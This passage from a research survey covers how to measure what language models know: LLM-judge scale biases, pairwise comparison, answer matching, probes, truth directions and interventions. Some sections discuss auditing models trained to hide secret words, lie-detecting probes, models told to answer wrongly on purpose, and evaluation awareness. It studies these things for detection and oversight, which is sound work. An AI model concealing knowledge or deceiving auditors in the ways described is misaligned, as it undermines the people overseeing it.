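A numerical scale lets a judge express degrees of quality, but judges use few of the numbers. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini grade the same answers on thirteen scales. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the top mark 78.9% of the time. It was grading its own answers, which may have made it more generous.

In another test, with a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. That is only 80% of the way up the scale, whereas 5 out of 5 is the top. As a result, on average 81.5% of the scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from the judge's scores on a 0-to-100 scale. Nobody would use such an odd scale in a real study, but the result suggests that the judge picks familiar numbers without adjusting them to the range.

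More ordinary changes had smaller effects. Replacing the 0-to-5 scale with a 0-to-10 scale moved 4.8% of scores for mathematics answers and 20% of scores for following detailed instructions by more than 10 points. Telling the judge to give an excellent answer the maximum score helped when answers were clearly right or wrong. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 65% of mathematics scores differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale, and the instruction cut that share to 3%. For general chat requests, the share fell only from 97% to 72%.

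A language model judge can still separate right from wrong answers well when its scores change with the scale it uses. Gemma-3-4B did so with an AUC of 0.875, but 88% of its scores changed by more than 10 points between two scales, so they can't be compared with scores from a study that used another scale.

Some numbers also carry their own meaning. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked judges how toxic a sentence was on a scale from −3 to 3, the ratings were 0.31 points too high on average, after conversion to a scale from 1 to 7. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) suggests that models treat zero as "not toxic" when it is the midpoint. Most such effects were small, and the average rating across all the judges and designs was within 0.11 points of the human average. But in the worst case, changing only the scale moved a judge's average by 0.93 points.

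Bunched scores produce many ties. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compared judges' ratings with GPT-4's preferences between pairs of answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave the preferred answer a higher rating in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in only 16.9%. Ties counted against the judges, so these figures don't mean that they usually rated the other answer higher. Averaging over the possible scores, as with written confidence numbers, could break many ties.

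Even describing what each score means can bias a judge. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) points out that a list of scores with descriptions is in effect a multiple-choice question, and finds that judges favour scores at particular positions in the list. Shuffling the list a few times reduced this error for most models.

### Comparing two answers

Judges don't need a common scale to say which of two answers is better. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline on 24 questions, using four judges. It measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the differences in the results come entirely from the systems. With a single judge and unlimited questions, reliability would reach 0.986 for comparisons but only 0.60 to 0.80 for scores. When judges give scores, they disagree about how good particular systems are, and more questions don't remove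 that disagreement.

Comparisons between answers show the same position bias as multiple-choice tests. In the same study, an answer gained 8.6 points on average from being shown first, and up to 25 points for one system. The high reliability therefore depends on asking in both orders and averaging the results. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, swapping the order reversed 32% of a very small Qwen model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of those from stronger MiniMax models.

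A judge that has to name a winner will do so even when the answers are about equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score each answer in a pair separately, and the average difference was 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. When the same judges compared the answers directly, they still picked winners, and often picked a different one when asked again. This inconsistency suggests that the answers were close in quality. Scores bunch together, so a small gap alone could hide a real difference, but a real difference should have led the judges to pick the same winner more consistently.

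Irrelevant features can also decide a close comparison. When *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) gave judges answers of equal quality, the judges rejected ties and tended to prefer assertive, wordy or flattering answers. Scores given to each answer separately changed much less, though this may be partly because a coarse score can't register a small influence, good or bad. Comparisons seem more sensitive to both quality and style. An auditor also can't learn from a comparison whether either of two oracle answers is true.

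### How sure the judge is

If people could tell when a judge model was likely to be wrong, they could check only the doubtful verdicts. The probability the model assigns to its verdict is often no help. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) report in *VERDI* that these probabilities exceed 0.999 when a judge has to give its verdict in a fixed data format. One likely reason is that the judge has already written its reasoning, which leaves little doubt about the next word.

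For three Qwen3.5 judges, the AUC of these probabilities was between 0.32 and 0.49, so the judges tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Qi and colleagues instead estimated confidence from the written reasoning, for example by testing whether the judge's individual checks agreed with its verdict. With this method, the AUC was between 0.56 and 0.70 for the Qwen judges and between 0.72 and 0.91 for GPT-4.1 mini. Reversing the worst of the original Qwen rankings would have done about as well, but that requires labelled cases. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) proposes linear probes on the judge's activations, which also require labelled cases.

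### When the format and the grader change together

Studies that compare formats often change the grader as well. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The questions came from five tests, including MMLU and BBQ, a test of social bias. The table shows the share of correct answers for MMLU and the share of safe or truthful answers for three of the others.

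| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |

The answer format changed which model appeared least sycophantic. In multiple choice, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion in 57% of its answers, compared with 42% for Claude Opus 4.6. In open answers, Opus resisted it in 75% and GPT-5.2 in 60%.

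Gringras warns that format and scoring are confounded in this comparison. A program extracted the chosen option from the multiple-choice replies, while an LLM judge graded the open answers. The differences in results could come from the format, the scoring, or both, so they don't show that a model behaves more safely when it writes freely.

A lenient judge could account for most of the gap on BBQ. If 94.3% of the open answers were really safe, a judge that passed all of those and 75% of the unsafe ones would rate 98.6% of the answers safe. A language model checked 30 of the graded answers and found none that the judge had wrongly passed. But at that rate, only about two of the 30 would be unsafe, so the check could easily have missed a lenient judge.

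The gap on MMLU has other possible causes. A model that knows 76.2% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score about 82%, so guessing would account for about six of the nine points. A few questions also made little sense without their options. Removing three of these from the 50 cut the gap from 8.8 to 6.0 points in the simpler of the study's two set-ups.

Gringras compared two ways of grading the same replies, which isolates the effect of the grader. The study found that replacing the judge with a search for words typical of refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. To isolate the effect of the format, a researcher could have the judge grade both the open answers and the text of the chosen options, and have people check a sample of each.

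### Matching answers against a reference

Judging is easier when the judge is given the right answer, because it doesn't have to solve the problem itself. In answer matching, which Chandak and colleagues recommend as a replacement for multiple choice, the tested model is given only the question and responds in its own words. A second model then receives the question, the response and a reference answer, and decides whether the response and the reference answer mean the same thing.

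They tested this on hard mathematics problems answered by Qwen2.5-7B, where a program could reliably check the free-form answers. The table shows how well each method agreed with that program, measured by Scott's π (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with the reference answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
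| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

The two DeepSeek results are the most informative, because the same model graded the same answers twice, only one time with the reference. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with the reference also beat a 671-billion-parameter model without it. The low figure for multiple choice has a different cause, since there the tested model had options to pick from.

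For subjects where no program can check the answers, people graded replies from four leading models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Recent models that judged the replies with a reference answer agreed with a human grader about as well as another human did. Judges without the reference answer did worse, and for the strongest of them, more than 80% of the errors were wrong answers marked correct. The human graders also compared each reply with the reference answer, so this test would not reveal mistakes in the reference answers.

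Vaugrante and Hagendorff also supplied the reference and found an average accuracy of 96.5% across ten models. That figure may be slightly high. For 553 of the 600 answers, they treated the verdict that at least 90% of the judge set-ups gave as correct, so a mistake made by nearly all the judges would count as a success.

Answer matching adds little cost, because models write shorter replies when they have no options to discuss. But it needs questions with a single right answer, so it doesn't suit summaries, translations or proofs. Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of their question set because the questions were too vague without their options or had several good answers. The remaining questions leaned towards science and mathematics. They didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving a vague answer or listing several answers.

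An activation oracle could unintentionally fool the matcher in the same way, since its free-form answers are often vague. The matcher's instructions should specify whether "a word the model is hiding" counts as a match for "moon". Matching then works well when the researchers chose the target model's secret themselves. An auditor who suspects a hidden objective has no reference answer, so she has to use a judge that doesn't need one or check the oracle's answer another way.

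## Is there a measure that does not depend on format?

A reference answer can show that a reply is wrong, but not whether the model or its activations contained the right answer. To find out which answer format most accurately reflects what they contain, researchers need a measurement that doesn't depend on format.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

A linear probe doesn't answer in words, so it can't produce a vague answer or lean towards yes because of a question's wording. But its fixed set of labels is still a closed format, and some of the knowledge it appears to detect may come from the probe's own training rather than from the model.

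Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. A probe trained to label words by part of speech could do well by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb, even if the activations contained nothing about grammar. In the control task, the researcher gives each distinct word a fixed random label, so "walk" might always be an adjective. The language model can't have learned these invented labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. On part-of-speech labelling, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

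Selectivity can mislead too. Activations usually contain the identity of the word, so a probe that reads them well can also learn which random label each word was given. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored about 94% on real labels and 74% on random ones. This made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is unlike the real one, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same random label. The best strategy for the random task is therefore to memorise each word's label.

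A control works best when it targets a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning would help the model answer. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for another.

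Random labels can't reveal a shortcut in the real labels. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B that distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each kind came from a different benchmark, so the probe could have been recognising the benchmark. When the researchers removed whatever they could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

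The conclusion that format explains the whole result goes too far. The benchmark and the kind of reasoning matched perfectly, so removing one also removed the other. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the kinds of reasoning differently.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish benchmark questions from real chat requests. When another model rewrote chat requests in the style of a benchmark, the probe classed 94.5% of them as tests. Retraining the probe on a mixture of prompts in which format no longer predicted the label cut this error to 7.2%. The retrained probe may still have learned something other than a prompt's purpose, because its training and test prompts came from the same four collections and each collection had only one label.

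### Probes in a new format

If a model represented truth the same way everywhere, a probe trained on plain statements would also work on questions. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that such probes often do. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B with statements about cities, animals, inventors and similar subjects, then applied them to questions. On MMLU, these probes generally separated right from wrong answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

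In another test, they sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question, and 55% of the answers were right. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were right, which implies that only about 20% of the rejected answers were right. The probe had therefore learned something that applied to questions it had never seen. The pattern also came from the language model's training, because in a copy of Llama with random weights, probes separated true from false statements with an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model.

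*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found a stronger effect of format in the assistant version of the same model. The paper compared plain statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the directions that separated true from false in the two formats were almost perpendicular. In some layers, probes trained on the plain statements did much worse on the statements that followed the question. Different wordings of the question produced similar directions, so the directions depended mainly on whether the model was reading a statement or judging it.

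The choice of layer may explain why these results differ, since Bao and colleagues read only one. Poulis and colleagues also found that in layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on positive statements ranked negative ones in almost exactly the wrong order. It had probably learned whether the city and the country belong together, which they do in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested a probe trained on plain text on chat-format text in Llama-3.3-70B. The probe had an AUC of 0.92 at layer 56 but was at chance in layers 24 to 30.

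Probes can transfer to each other's data even when their directions are nearly perpendicular. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of probes in Llama-3.3-70B. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. This rose to 98% when they used a version of the cosine that gives little weight to dimensions along which the activations hardly vary.

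Their probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds, but the AUC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changed its answer to match the user's. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. So there was a shared direction, but examples of one kind were not enough to find it. An auditor whose probe fails in a new format can't conclude that the information is missing.

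Small changes in wording may matter less. *Did you lie?* (2026) trained lie-detecting probes on activations from a model's answer to a follow-up question. Median balanced accuracy was 0.82 when the question was whether the model had lied, and 0.79 when the question was whether it had been honest or truthful.

Shi, Li and colleagues measured how much the activations themselves depend on the way of asking. For *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (2026), they took 4,411 facts and mathematics problems and varied the wording, format, context and language of each question. They recorded the activation just before the answer and removed any shift shared by all the items. They then divided the remaining shift by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind. If the result is *d*, the stability score is

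$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{1+d}$$

On factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.41, which corresponds to a *d* of about 1.4. In that model, changing how a question was asked typically moved the activation further than the distance between two different facts. Llama3-70B was steadier, scoring 0.64, or a *d* of about 0.6. The facts still kept much the same arrangement relative to one another, with rank correlations between their distances of 0.85 and 0.92.

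Among questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in their original form, its accuracy in new forms was 84% for those with steadier activations and 66% for those with less steady ones. Familiar facts could have both steadier activations and more reliable answers, so this difference doesn't show that stability caused the accuracy. Still, an activation recorded in one format seems to reflect that format as well as what the model knows.

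### Ranking many possible answers

Instead of asking whether one answer is right, researchers can test whether a model ranks right answers above wrong ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge this way. For a question *q*, let Ω be all the pairs of a right answer *a* and a plausible wrong answer *b*, and let *S* be any score that the model gives an answer. The model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

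$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,b)\in\Omega} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\right]$$

The full definition averages $K_q$ over every wording of the question. It works like an AUC within one question.

The definition extends to hidden knowledge, which a model has if some score based on its internal activations ranks answers better than every score based on its output probabilities.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used an LLM to grade them, and added the right answer if the model had never produced it. They then compared a linear probe with three scores taken from the model's output: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability the model assigns to the answer being correct.

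The probe ranked answers better in all twelve combinations of model and type of question. The average gap was 40% of the best output score, so an output score of 0.50 would correspond to an internal score of 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Llama-3-8B.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo Buses" almost none. The two right and four wrong answers formed eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The answer's probability ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) five and the probe all eight.

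For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Forced choice had similarly identified secret words that oracles never wrote in twenty samples. The practical gain was small because a probe can only rank the answers it is given. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the samples whenever it was missing would have raised accuracy to 32.0%.

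Some of the gap may arise because the probe learned from about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, while the output scores used no labels. A fairer comparison would train a classifier on the output scores with the same labels. P(True) was also the best output score in every case, so the size of the gap depends on how well researchers question the model. The definition covers every wording of a question, but the experiment used only one wording per question to save computing time.

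Later studies have used similar measures, but the differences affect what they show. *LUMOS* (2026) trains a probe on right and wrong answers but reports the probe's average score for right answers only. A probe that scored every answer highly would do well on that measure but badly on Gekhman and colleagues' ranking.

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) compared three ways of testing 18 models on the mythology of ten cultures. With ten options each, a probe was right 79% of the time and multiple-choice answers 67%. Free answers were right 26% of the time, so most of the drop in accuracy was between multiple choice and free answers. But a baseline that used only surface features scored 60%, so the probe's 12-point lead over multiple choice may not reflect extra knowledge of mythology.

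Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, added a useful baseline of questions the model can't answer. The method records the activation at the end of each listed option. On questions whose answers the model knows, it subtracts the average activation for the wrong options from the activation for the right one, then averages these differences across questions to get a direction. On a new question, the option furthest along that direction counts as the one the model recognises.

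Dingeto told eight models to give wrong answers to questions they knew. The method still picked the right option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions they didn't know. Clues in the options should have helped with both kinds of question, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. However, identifying the right option helps a model avoid it, so the model's activations may mark that option more clearly than they would mark a fact the task didn't require.

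When researchers used unlearning to remove knowledge from a model, the method's accuracy fell to its level on questions whose answers the model didn't know. Dingeto can therefore often distinguish a model that is hiding an answer from one that can't currently produce it. But light retraining can bring back some unlearned knowledge, so a low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone from the weights.

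### Planted knowledge

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting the knowledge themselves, as they did with the people in PersonaQA and the hidden-word models. They then know the right answer and can check that the model learned it. But they can't be sure that the knowledge is present in the particular activations they read, or that the model stores it the same way as an ordinary belief.

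Bersia and Gaintseva used planted words to look for failures in the oracle itself. They trained four target models for each of their five words, varying whether the models refused to reveal the word and how much ordinary conversation their training included. A "leaf" oracle was trained on the same questions and answers as an ordinary oracle, but every activation came from a model that was hiding "leaf".

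The resulting oracles often missed their own target's word. Even counting close associations, such as "tree" for "leaf", they found it only 51% of the time on the models that gave hints, compared with 99% for the ordinary oracle. These oracles probably learned to ignore the word because it was always present in training but was never the answer to a question.

The clearest test used a target model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". The table shows the average probability that each oracle assigned to the two words while the target gave hints.

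| Source of the oracle's training activations | "leaf" | "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 6.0% | 32.0% |
| "Leaf" model | 1.1% | 23.9% |
| "Moon" model | 6.9% | 14.3% |

All three oracles read the same activations, so the differences must come from the oracles. Each specialised oracle mainly lost the word it had trained with.

Bersia and Gaintseva then undid the oracles' training in six layers at a time. Undoing it in layers 18 to 23 made each oracle's own word 1.5 to 3 times as probable. This suggests that training had changed how the oracle turned the information into words. But they tested only the oracle's own word, so undoing the training might have made other secret words more probable too.

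The oracle's confidence did not drop when its answers got worse. In the hint test for "leaf", the specialised oracle gave its top answer an average probability of 86%, slightly more than the ordinary oracle's 80%, even though the probability of "leaf" had fallen from 63% to 28%.

The probes on the target models themselves in this study may also have detected only which model they were applied to, not the secret word. They identified the secret more than 98% of the time even when the models were doing arithmetic or answering other unrelated questions. The paper also reports that probes transferred between separately trained models with the same secret, which is better evidence that they detected the word, but those models shared much of their training data.

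### Changing the activations

To test whether a model uses what a probe finds, researchers change the activations and see whether the answers change. When Dingeto added the recognition direction to the activations of a wrong option, Gemma-2-9B chose that option 18.9% of the time. Adding a random direction led the model to choose it 0.5% of the time, and adding the direction for the option's letter never did. The model's answers therefore depend on something along the recognition direction, although adding that direction usually did not make the model choose the option.

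Random directions are an important control because any large disturbance can alter an answer. When Sahoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B along the directions that seemed to separate kinds of reasoning, accuracy recovered in 40% of cases. It recovered in 32% with random directions, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Ying and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses its general truth direction by steering the model along it. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log odds of a right answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction may be useful for monitoring although the model doesn't use it to answer. But the results are weak evidence about what the model uses, because the changes multiply the odds by only about 1.05 and 0.93, and the test used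 one layer and one steering strength.

Adjusting a model's activations in a way that was found using one answer format may not help much in another. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) used multiple-choice questions to find an adjustment for Qwen2.5-7B, then applied it to free answers. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA, hardly changed on questions about age bias, and fell by 0.9 points on school mathematics.

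A successful intervention shows that the model's answer can depend on the altered activation, but not that it normally does, because adding a large vector can produce a state that the model would never reach by itself. Copying an activation from another ordinary run reduces this problem. Jang and colleagues restored a model's access to invented capitals by replacing one activation in this way. If an intervention fails, the model may still use the information, because it may hold another copy elsewhere.

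### Decodable, used and sayable

These measurements disagree partly because "the model represents X" can mean different things:

| Meaning | Evidence for it | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable: someone can recover X from the activations | A probe or ranking of candidates beats controls for guessing and shortcuts | X may be in another layer or a form that the method can't read |
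| Used: X affects what the model does | Changing X in the activations changes the answer in the expected way | The model may have another copy of X |
| Sayable: the model or an oracle can put X into words | An open-ended answer names X, and neither the text nor a guess explains it | Another question or another oracle may bring X out |

Open-ended questions test whether the model or oracle can state a piece of information. Multiple-choice questions, forced choice and yes/no probabilities are better suited to finding information that is decodable but that the model or oracle doesn't write. To show that the model uses the information, all of these formats need to be combined with an intervention or some other evidence about behaviour.

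Whether information is "sayable" also depends on which model is answering. A model whose secret word is "leaf" must be using that word if it gives good hints, and an ordinary oracle can usually name it. But the model has learned not to say the word, and an oracle trained on its activations often can't name it either. If that oracle gave a false open-ended answer, the fault would be in the oracle, since the model has the information.

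Researchers can decode a signal from a model's activations without evidence that the model uses it. For example, they can use the logit lens to detect a "yes" that fades before the output. To show that the model uses a signal, researchers would have to remove it and find that the reply changes.
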